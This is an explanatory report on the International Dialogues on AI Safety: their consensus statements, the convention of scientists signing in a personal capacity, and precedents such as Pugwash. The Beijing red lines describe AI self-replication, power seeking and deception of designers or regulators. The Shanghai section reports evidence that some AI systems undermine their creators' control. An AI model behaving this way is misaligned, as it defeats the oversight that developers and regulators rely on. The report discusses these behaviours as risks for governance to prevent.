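# Signing in a personal capacity at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS)

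## What the scientists sign, and what "personal capacity" means

On 10 and 11 March 2024, AI scientists and governance experts from China and the West met in Beijing and signed a joint text listing things that AI systems should never do or be able to do. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are both based in Canada and have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. There were 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. All signed as individuals, and no state was a party to the text.

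The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in October 2023 and held its fifth meeting in April 2026. Each meeting has ended with a consensus statement that participants sign. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Bengio; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

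Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the US non-profit that now runs the series. SAIF started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a research group, which announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the forum had become independent. SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' own account, IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. However, executives and researchers from AI companies have attended and signed.

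### The five statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and the organisers call it IDAIS-Oxford. Some press accounts wrongly put it at Bletchley Park, probably because the scientists released their statement the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit there on 1 November. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories asked governments to make developers register models above a certain capability threshold and submit to independent audits. They also wanted "clear red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies, but they did not specify where the lines should run. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of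 their AI research budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

IDAIS-Beijing supplied the list five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, which the signatories described as a first, non-exhaustive set:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement. Unless humans explicitly approve and assist, an AI system should have no means of copying or improving itself. This applies to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability.
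2. Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Assisting weapon development. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
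5. Deception. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Differences in wording affect how the lines can be enforced. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception rule out abilities, which a tester can look for before release, while the line on power seeking rules out conduct, and somebody has to judge what counts as "unduly". The other lines depend on the one on deception, because no test can be trusted if the system can fool its testers.

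To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met common standards. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. The signatories also repeated the Oxford demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

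IDAIS-Venice followed on 5–8 September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts from the idea that every country shares the risks of advanced AI and so benefits from reducing them. The signatories called on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities, and made three proposals.

The first was for emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. National AI safety authorities would meet in a new international body and commit to registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, and agreeing on contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs, set in advance, that call for a response). Over time the body could set standards for checking that states apply the rules at home, with market access as the reward for compliance.

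The second was a safety assurance framework. Before deploying a model that exceeds specified capability thresholds, a developer would have to produce a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Models below an "early-warning threshold", where a system may be close to crossing one of the Beijing red lines, would need only limited testing. Independent auditors would examine developers' claims, and monitoring would continue after release.

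The third proposal was independent global research on safety and verification, paid for by dedicated funds. The research would give states ways to check developers' claims about their models and, eventually, other states' claims. The signatories had in mind methods such as outside audits, software audit trails and mechanisms built into AI chips.

IDAIS-Shanghai, held on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with deception. The signatories pointed to evidence that some AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, research into systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate them.

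IDAIS-London met at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026 and turned to the misuse of AI by people. Its statement appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They recommended that states recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

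### Official, mixed and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort international talks into tracks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), defines Track 1.5 talks as those in which government officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside non-government experts. Track II talks bring together unofficial participants from each side, and by USIP's definition no government takes part.

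The term "Track Two" goes back to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer who used it in 1981 for informal contact between members of adversarial groups or nations who hope to help resolve their conflict. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Jones regrets that the word "diplomacy" became attached to the term, because diplomats officially represent their countries and people in Track Two talks very rarely do.

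Jones also defines Track II more loosely than USIP does, allowing officials to take part if they act in their "private capacity". This matters for IDAIS because a serving official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement. Her participation would make Venice a Track 1.5 meeting under USIP's definition, but it can remain Track II under Jones's if she took part in a private capacity.

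The definition of "personal capacity" closest to IDAIS comes from Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers published the same day as the Oxford statement. In a footnote citing page 25 of Jones's book, they write that Track II participants may keep links to their governments, for instance through close professional contacts, but "are understood to be speaking in a personal capacity". On this definition, a participant can have spent her career in a foreign ministry and still lunch with its officials, but she cannot represent it. The word "understood" matters too, because the convention holds only if the listeners share it. A participant who thinks she is speaking for herself gains little if her audience thinks she is speaking for her government.

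The convention exists partly so that people can speak freely. Jennifer Staats of USIP notes that Track II participants usually know their government's position but are not necessarily expected to defend it. The convention also offers some protection at home. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may mistake a participant's actions for an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. The Logan Act of 1799, which Jones quotes, makes it an offence for a US citizen to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. A call for AI safety rules probably does not concern a "dispute" in that sense. Signing in a personal capacity makes clear that signatories are not posing as envoys, but it does not exempt them from the Act, which applies to people who lack authority.

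### Where the rule is written down

IDAIS does not appear to print the personal-capacity rule alongside its statements. The Oxford release contains the text and a table of names and posts, but no line about capacity. The Beijing and Venice texts also have no such line in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI governance documents, although its editors caution that their plain-text copies may omit footnotes. The London statement's only footnote defines "non-state actors". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes the signature lists for the first four meetings, including Shanghai, but has no note on whether the job titles serve only to identify people.

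Other organisers print a personal-capacity disclaimer. A document from the INHR/CNAS dialogue on AI and biotechnology, in which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes part, includes the sentence "Working group members participated in their individual capacities." Its drafters add that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. That second disclaimer would hardly suit IDAIS, whose participants sign the whole text by name. People around IDAIS are familiar with the phrase "personal capacity". When FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board, the announcement described him as "operating in a personal capacity". The phrase may have been left out of the IDAIS statements deliberately, or the participants may have taken the point for granted.

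The claim that IDAIS signatories act in a personal capacity is therefore an inference from the dialogues' format and signature lists. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best written evidence for the format. The paper, whose co-author Saad Siddiqui works at SAIF, classes IDAIS as Track II diplomacy, which it defines as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors from different countries. The guide by Guest and colleagues, who include SAIF co-founder Fynn Heide, is consistent with this. It recommends dialogues whose participants do not officially represent their governments, but it is general advice about this type of meeting and does not set rules for IDAIS.

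The lists are weaker evidence. They list only people as signatories, not ministries or companies, and they give no title for Fu Ying. But most of the other names have a post beside them, which a reader who didn't know the convention could take as a sign of authority to sign for the institution.

### Person, employer, state

On the personal-capacity reading, a signature on one of these texts commits only the person who signs, not their employer or state, and only to an opinion. Nearly everything in the five statements is a request to somebody else, usually a government or a developer. The Beijing signatories did write "We should immediately implement domestic registration", but no professor can register a country's AI models, so "we" has to mean something like humanity, or its governments. Signatories put their reputations at stake, because colleagues and journalists can later ask whether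 they still believe what they signed.

Readers can easily mistake a signatory's endorsement for their employer's. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the statement in Beijing, and *Topics for track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), refers to its "corporate signatories". But Zhipu did not sign as a company. By signing, Zhang called on AI developers, including Zhipu, to put a third of their research budgets into safety, but he did not commit the company to anything. Zhipu made promises in its own name two months later, when it joined the company pledges at the AI Seoul Summit, as Siddiqui and colleagues record.

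Sixteen developers signed the Seoul pledges, so outsiders could check whether each had kept them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil-society tracker showing that six had fully met the pledges by the deadline, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. Nobody could check compliance with the Beijing statement this way, because no company had committed to anything in it.

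States are even further removed from the IDAIS statements, yet people often describe the statements in ways that suggest states were involved. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) lists passages from IDAIS texts alongside the Bletchley Declaration as "Joint statements including representatives from the United States and China". Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither has signed an IDAIS statement. AGORA's editors record the Beijing text as "enacted" on 11 March 2024, as if it were a law. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a news item from Yao's own institute, Tsinghua IIIS, calls the London text a "declaration". The Chinese government's conduct is a better guide to its position. In May 2024, two months after Fu Ying and other prominent Chinese figures had signed in Beijing, China did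 not join the intergovernmental statement at the Seoul summit.

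## Earlier unofficial dialogues and the rules they set

Scientists signed political texts in their own names long before IDAIS. The best-known example is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, and most had won Nobel Prizes. They warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race, urged governments to settle disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to hold a conference on the danger. They said they were speaking simply as human beings, and not on behalf of any country or religion.

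Journalists at the launch were more interested in the signatories' politics. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, presided over the communist-dominated World Peace Council, and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld was one of its vice-presidents. No Soviet scientist signed. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) collects archival research on the manifesto and what followed, and Fabian Lüscher's chapter describes an attempt to get a Soviet signature. Russell sent a draft to Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a senior Soviet physicist, in April 1955. Although Russell wanted only a personal signature, the Communist Party leadership had to approve Skobel'tsyn's reply, which was cautiously positive but asked for a meeting to edit the text. Russell published without any Soviet edits, which may be why Skobel'tsyn did not sign.

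The conference took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists attended, and Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for it. It became the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which continue today. Russell had explained the ground rules to the Soviet chemist Aleksandr Topchiev the previous October. Participants would come as scientists and not as politicians, resolutions should be unanimous, and disputed political questions would stay off the agenda. Russell also asked Topchiev what he made of the uprising in Hungary, then two days old. Topchiev replied that it was hard to say, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. His wish for Soviet newspapers suggests that he was not speaking only for himself.

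Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash as secretary general from 1959 to 1973, wrote in a 1962 report that scientists came to the conferences as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves". The organisers supported this convention with practical rules. A small Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, nobody could become a formal member, and discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, so participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the same rule for AI safety dialogues.

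Pugwash's leaders also claimed that scientists shared a common language and could set aside their national loyalties, at least for the length of a discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims "myths" and write that the leaders mostly knew they were unattainable. Participants took national positions at every meeting, especially during crises. But the myths were useful because they gave scientists a reason to come and helped keep them coming when relations were bad.

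### Whom the participants answered to

The party leadership approved four people for the Soviet delegation to the first conference. Three were scientists from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide but also monitored the meeting for the KGB. A month later Topchiev filed a full report to the Academy's leadership.

That August the party had 198 Soviet scientists sign a statement calling for an immediate ban on nuclear weapons. The statement praised the Pugwash meeting and supported the Soviet government's own proposal, made two months earlier, to halt nuclear tests without inspections. It looks much like the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in which eminent scientists also put their names to a warning about nuclear war, and a reader would have to know who had asked for the signatures to tell the two apart.

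Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended Pugwash conferences, recalled that Soviet delegates always represented their government's positions, whereas western scientists could give their own views. Lüscher thinks this underestimates the Soviet scientists, who were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues and had to satisfy both. Weisskopf saw their closeness to the government as an advantage because anything he told them could quickly reach policymakers in Moscow. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". Scientists in a centralised system were less free than western scientists to criticise their government, but they had better access to it, whereas western scientists often struggled to get a hearing.

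China's early participation followed the Soviet pattern. Gordon Barrett's chapter in Kraft and Sachse describes how Chinese foreign-relations officials selected, prepared and debriefed Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist who was the only Chinese participant at the Pugwash conferences he attended in 1958 and 1959. By 1960 officials in Beijing had decided that Soviet, American and British interests dominated Pugwash. Zhou endorsed that view, though Barrett suspects he was following the prevailing political line. China sent a delegation to the Moscow conference that year and then stayed away for 25 years.

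Individual scientists tried to bring China back. In 1965 Dorothy Hodgkin, a British Nobel laureate in chemistry who then held no post in Pugwash, approached the Chinese ambassador in Ghana and the Ghanaian president about a small meeting in Accra. Her American partners did not mind whether it carried the Pugwash name, as long as Chinese scientists came. A coup in Ghana in February 1966 ended the plan. Hodgkin's personal standing had gained her access that formal invitations had not, but she still needed Beijing's consent for a Chinese delegation to attend.

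The Americans were freer, though their government took an interest in what they said. According to British Foreign Office minutes from 1965, the US State Department sent no official representative to Pugwash so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting", but it discreetly briefed the American participants. Bernard Feld, the physicist who chaired the US group, admitted to a colleague that he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual at the Venice conference that year because people in Washington were treating it as a test. As far as the record shows, nobody had instructed him to do so.

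### Eaton's money and the quarrel over statements

Eaton's support became a problem for the American group almost at once. He spoke publicly of his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. Three American members of the Continuing Committee wrote to newspapers to play down his role, and in the early 1960s the group decided to stop taking his money.

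Eaton's money was hard to replace. Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse describes a 1963 fundraising drive in which the group approached about thirty foundations. Feld counted fifteen of them as "flops", and seven of the nine proposals then outstanding also failed. By 1967 a fundraiser was asking Eaton for $10,000 again. His support had made Pugwash look too close to communism in Washington, but the break with him hurt it in Beijing, where officials liked his politics and took the Americans' treatment of him as proof of "reactionary" American influence.

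Guest and colleagues conclude that organisers of AI dialogues should take money from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish position. SAIF also refuses money from corporate AI labs, which addresses suspicion of industry influence.

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both sent greetings to the conferences, Johnson in early 1964. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, turned down a request for another. A State Department official had warned Bundy that a message could hurt Johnson in an election year because of criticism in Congress. A 1961 report by Thomas Dodd's Senate subcommittee had portrayed the conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as dupes. Rubinson finds little evidence that Johnson could seriously have expected an attack over a greeting. But Johnson had other reasons to keep his distance.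 He did not want scientists shaping national security policy, and many of them opposed his war in Vietnam.

The conferences' public statements made matters worse. After the 1964 meeting at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, the Continuing Committee issued a press release reporting that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a multilateral nuclear force within NATO. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, complained to Feld of a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". After the Venice conference, Thompson warned that the US government would probably lose sympathy for such meetings unless the statements became more balanced or stopped. Feld thought access to influential scientists in Eastern Europe justified giving the Soviets a small propaganda advantage.

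Thompson's complaint shows that the US government cared what the participants concluded, even though by convention they represented only themselves. It cared because a conference statement carried the authority of the whole gathering, including the Americans, and the Soviet side could quote it.

### Did Pugwash shape the treaties?

The strongest case for Pugwash's influence is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all nuclear tests except those underground. Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences had discussed some aspect of a test ban, often how to verify one. Guest and colleagues report that the conferences are credited with contributing to this treaty and to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

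Most of the evidence linking Pugwash to the test ban concerns Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He attended the second conference in 1958 and afterwards told President Eisenhower and his science advisers that a ban would not endanger US security. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. He then became Kennedy's science adviser. In a 1987 letter, he wrote that his Soviet contacts from Pugwash had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

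This is good testimony, but it comes from a participant looking back after more than twenty years, and Wiesner had influence because he worked in the White House. Other Pugwash scientists found it harder to be heard. Eisenhower's adviser George Kistiakowsky said in 1960 that he was not at all sure the conferences had any value, and Rubinson judges their effect on US policy in the late 1950s to have been "intermittent and sporadic". The American Norman Cousins also carried messages unofficially between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty, and both leaders had just seen in the crises over Berlin and Cuba how close a nuclear war could be.

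The Pugwash connection became a liability during the Senate hearings on the treaty. Conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists at the Moscow conference of lying to Wiesner while their government prepared new tests. Pugwash had hoped to build trust, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the treaty by saying that it did not rest on trust.

There is less evidence that Pugwash influenced the later treaties. Kraft and Sachse cite historians who see it as a source of ideas for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and a study by Bernd Kubbig of its role in the missile treaty, in which he calls the scientists "icebreakers". But the editors do not claim to have settled the matter. Pugwash's leaders preferred conversation and the telephone to paper, and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. Kraft and Sachse prefer not to focus on influence in the narrow sense, and suggest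 that Pugwash's long life is itself a sign of its usefulness. That is weak evidence, because an organisation can last for decades without changing a treaty. The evidence suggests that Pugwash gave Wiesner contacts and information that he used in working for the test ban, but nobody has shown that a Pugwash statement led a government to sign an agreement.

### Officials in their private capacities

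In Asia, the convention also covers people who still work for governments. Research institutes from around the region founded the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) in 1993 as an unofficial forum on security. Serving officials attend alongside academics, but "in their private capacities". Like the Venice meeting, CSCAP could be classed as Track II or Track 1.5, depending on the definition.

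Herman Kraft, a political scientist from the Philippines, argued in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000) that staying close to governments gives institutes a better chance of influencing them but limits how far they can depart from official policy. His argument also fits the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. It applies to the Singaporean official who signed in Venice too, because an official who signs in a personal capacity still works for her ministry or agency.

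### Today's US–China dialogues

Several dialogues besides IDAIS bring Americans and Chinese together to talk about AI, and they publish in different ways. One, on AI and national security, is run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University, and was seven years old by 2026. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, two former US officials who take part, describe talks among former officials and experts based on mutual interest rather than trust. Edelman presented the work at a UN conference in Geneva with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. He says the dialogue produces ideas about where the two countries' policies might overlap, and that governments are free to ignore them. Neither Edelman nor Hass mentions a signed text.

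Hass and Edelman also discuss the announcement by Presidents Trump and Xi that their governments would resume official talks on AI, but they do not claim that their own dialogue brought this about. Hass calls the Biden administration's one attempt at such talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Helping governments avoid that mistake would be a modest but real use for an unofficial dialogue.

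A second dialogue does publish an agreed text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is the "Consensus Agreement" from the eighth meeting in the series, held in Beijing in October 2025. Among other things, the participants wanted both countries to promote work on AI safety red lines under the United Nations, and to set up a dialogue between leading labs and safety experts on loss of control over AI. The document lists 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates, including Xiao Qian, with their posts, but it has no signatures and does not mention personal capacity. It attributes its conclusions to "both sides", and sometimes to "the Chinese side" or "the U.S. side". A reader could easily take these for the two governments, although the delegates were former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry.

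The INHR/CNAS dialogue, whose disclaimer about individual capacities appears above, mainly covers the safety of military AI. Its participants include retired generals and diplomats from 13 countries, Russia among them. A working group on AI and biotechnology began meeting in May 2024 and produced 20 recommendations to governments, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* ends with a list of 15 organisations that endorse the text, rather than signatures from the participants. The organisations include Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS co-hosts the dialogue and its experts helped with the drafting, but it is not on the list because it does not make institutional endorsements.

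These forms differ most in who is accountable for the text and what someone who disagrees with it can do. Organisational endorsement falls between a personal signature and a declaration by states, such as the Bletchley Declaration.

| Form | Examples | Who answers for the text | What a participant who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named individuals sign | Russell–Einstein Manifesto; IDAIS statements | Each signatory, for himself or herself | Decline to sign |
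| A group issues the text | Pugwash conference statements; the 2025 "Consensus Agreement" | The group or its committee | Object during drafting, though readers may never learn of it |
| Organisations endorse | INHR/CNAS recommendations | The 15 organisations | Point to the printed disclaimer |
| States agree | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Follow the government's decision or resign |

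Pugwash's quarrels with the State Department are a reason to prefer statements signed by individuals. Feld had to defend texts issued on behalf of a whole conference, whether or not he agreed with every line. Someone who dislikes an IDAIS statement can decline to sign it, so nobody can quote it against them.

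## How a statement is drafted, signed and passed to governments

The IDAIS process starts with an invitation, and participants decide near the end whether to sign the statement. In Beijing the last step was a meeting with senior Chinese officials. The organisers have published short accounts of the dialogues, with their timetable and results, but have disclosed very little about how participants write the text.

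### From invitation to signature

SAIF organised the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that builds large AI models. Guest and colleagues, in their guide for organisers published the previous October, call BAAI a "quasi-government organization" and note that the central and city governments fund it. Participants attended in a personal capacity, but BAAI was close to the state, and three of its leaders signed the statement.

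The organisers do not appear to have explained how they choose participants, or whether Chinese participants need anyone's permission to come. The guide gives some idea of their thinking, because Fynn Heide co-wrote it before he co-founded SAIF. It recommends inviting people who are well connected to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence and willing to look beyond official positions. It may be hard to find both qualities in one person, as the dilemma Herman Kraft described in Asia suggests. The guide also recommends balancing newcomers, who widen the network, with returning participants, who build stronger relationships. Of the 24 people who signed in Beijing, 11 had signed at Oxford. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and Heide.

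According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants in the Beijing dialogue spent the first day at the Aman Summer Palace, where they shared research agendas and discussed possible regulation. The discussion ended in the consensus statement. Somebody probably arrived with a draft, since the 24 people had only a day to agree on five red lines and a plan for enforcing them. But FAR.AI does not name a drafter, explain how the group settled objections, or say what it counted as consensus.

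Guest and colleagues suggest that a facilitator can point out when participants are talking past each other and hand a deadlocked question to a small working group. They say organisers may bring their own proposals but should leave participants real room to shape the result. Whether the Beijing meeting worked this way is unknown.

The Venice participants had longer, spending the first half of the three-day event developing the statement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, who joined for the second half. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, arrived on the second day and signed the statement. Others seem to have largely developed the text before she came, and the organisers have not said whether she could still change it. Hinton signed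 after taking part remotely, according to *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, a New York Times report reprinted by Portside. A signature on an IDAIS statement therefore doesn't show that the person helped to write it or attended in person.

Some people also attend without signing. The IDAIS site lists Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees of the 2025 Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. The list of signatories includes two of the laboratory's researchers but not Zhou, and the site doesn't explain why.

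### Two languages

IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, so people in both countries can read what their own experts signed. The two versions do not always match. The English title of the Beijing statement was "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence", but AI Safety in China translates the Chinese title as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which does not mention red lines. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security. In an agreed text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, participants in the 2025 US–China dialogue on the digital economy warned that the word does not correspond neatly to American usage.

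The London statement has larger discrepancies. Tsinghua AIR prints the English original and an official Chinese translation on the same page. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. These are probably slips, but the definitions of "non-state actors" also differ. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking group working for a government would arguably fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one, which matters because the statement asks states to act against such groups. Participants presumably signed the English text, since it is the original, but Chinese readers will judge them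 by the translation.

The delay before publication has varied. The ITU dates the Oxford meeting to 18–20 October 2023, and the text came out on 31 October. FAR.AI posted its account of the Beijing meeting six days after it ended. Tsinghua AIR posted the London text more than five weeks after that meeting ended. After the Venice meeting, Gardels (2024) printed the three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine he edits. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting.

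### Meeting the officials

On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doesn't name or quote any of them. This is the organisers' description of a private meeting, where officials can express enthusiasm in a way that commits them to little.

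The Shanghai participants also presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The Venice audience included former leaders, who can pass a statement to people in power but cannot adopt it themselves. The organisers' accounts of the first four meetings mention no similar session with American officials. Individual signatories may have briefed governments privately. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations. Such conversations rarely leave a public record, so outsiders can see only part of how a statement reaches governments.

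### What a personal signature does

Official delegates need a mandate, meaning instructions about what they may accept, and may have to check new wording with their government. People who sign for themselves can agree to a sentence on the spot, provided their government and employer really leave them free to do so. Guest and colleagues want participants to work out together what is true rather than negotiate, and suggest that facilitators make clear that everyone present represents only themselves. They also want participants to understand how little influence some of the others have over their own institutions. Otherwise, trust suffers when a company or university acts against the views its researcher expressed at the dialogue.

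Signing in a personal capacity also leaves governments uncommitted. In the Brookings podcast of July 2026, Edelman said that Track II talks leave governments with "total deniability in the outcomes of those processes". He compared this with the UN's groups of governmental experts, whose results governments can adopt in part or reject. He did not mention IDAIS, but the point applies to it. After the Beijing meeting, the Chinese government could quote the red lines as the view of leading scientists, adopt one of the lines, or ignore them all, without breaking a promise.

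Deniability at IDAIS may be less than "total". A government will find it harder to disown a text that one of its serving officials has signed, or that its senior officials have welcomed in person. Keeping those officials anonymous, as FAR.AI did, helps preserve deniability. Some participants in other dialogues would accept less deniability. The 2025 digital economy text called for Track II channels to be "formally linked" to official talks in 2026. That would give unofficial proposals a clearer route into government, but it would also make it harder for governments to deny involvement in them.

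Third, signing affects what people know about each other. Guest and colleagues worry that the United States and China might each hold back on safety measures because each expects the other not to reciprocate. A private talk can correct that belief only for its participants. A published text can create common knowledge, where everyone knows that experts on both sides are worried and knows that the others know it too. An unsigned summary could do some of this, but signatures show readers exactly who holds the view.

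Bengio and Russell had warned about extreme AI risks before, so readers learned little from their signatures in Beijing. AI Safety in China gave more weight to the signatures of Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, because neither had previously expressed major concerns about such risks.

A signature is also only a rough guide to the signatory's views on each detail. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed the Beijing demand for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. At a public discussion later that month, he supported at least 10 or 15 per cent. The two positions are compatible if he regarded the lower figure as a realistic start, but anyone who had read only the statement would have expected him to ask for more.

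### Naming participants or protecting them

Organisers who want common knowledge have a reason to publish names, but participants may prefer to stay anonymous so they can speak freely. Guest and colleagues distinguish two kinds of confidentiality and recommend the Chatham House Rule, which covers who said what. The rule makes people more candid and stops a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. They accept that it also makes people less accountable, but think it is worthwhile for this kind of meeting.

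Guest and colleagues are less sure about keeping secret who attended. Secrecy lowers the political risk for participants and protects them from being linked to a controversial figure who attends. But people known to be working on safety may gain credibility, which gives them a reason to come and may help them change things afterwards. A summary by unnamed experts would also attract less attention. As a compromise, the guide suggests naming only those who benefit from publicity and saying openly that others attended. The other names would be kept only from the public, since Guest and colleagues think it neither possible nor desirable to hide participants from governments.

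Guest and colleagues give the Asilomar conference of 1975 as a counter-example. Scientists there discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA research and suggested safety guidelines. Paul Berg, the main organiser, invited journalists and later argued that their presence made the recommendations more legitimate because nobody could call the conference secretive. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement. Guest and colleagues suspect that this kind of legitimacy usually matters less than candour, but they would consider Berg's approach for a dialogue that needed wide public acceptance.

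IDAIS chose to name the people who sign. The CHAI release published the same day as the guide listed all 19 Oxford signatories, including Heide, who was also the press contact. But the organisers do not publish full lists of attendees or reveal who argued for what. In practice this comes close to the guide's compromise.

### Who signed

The table counts the signatories of the first four statements, as listed on the organisers' site. Each person appears once, under the first post given beside their name. The site gives no post for Fu Ying, who appears in the table as a former official.

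| Role | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 14 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Companies | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Former officials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| State, intergovernmental and standards bodies | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| No post given | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |

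For London, Tsinghua IIIS names the four original conveners as signatories, alongside "numerous other prominent AI researchers".

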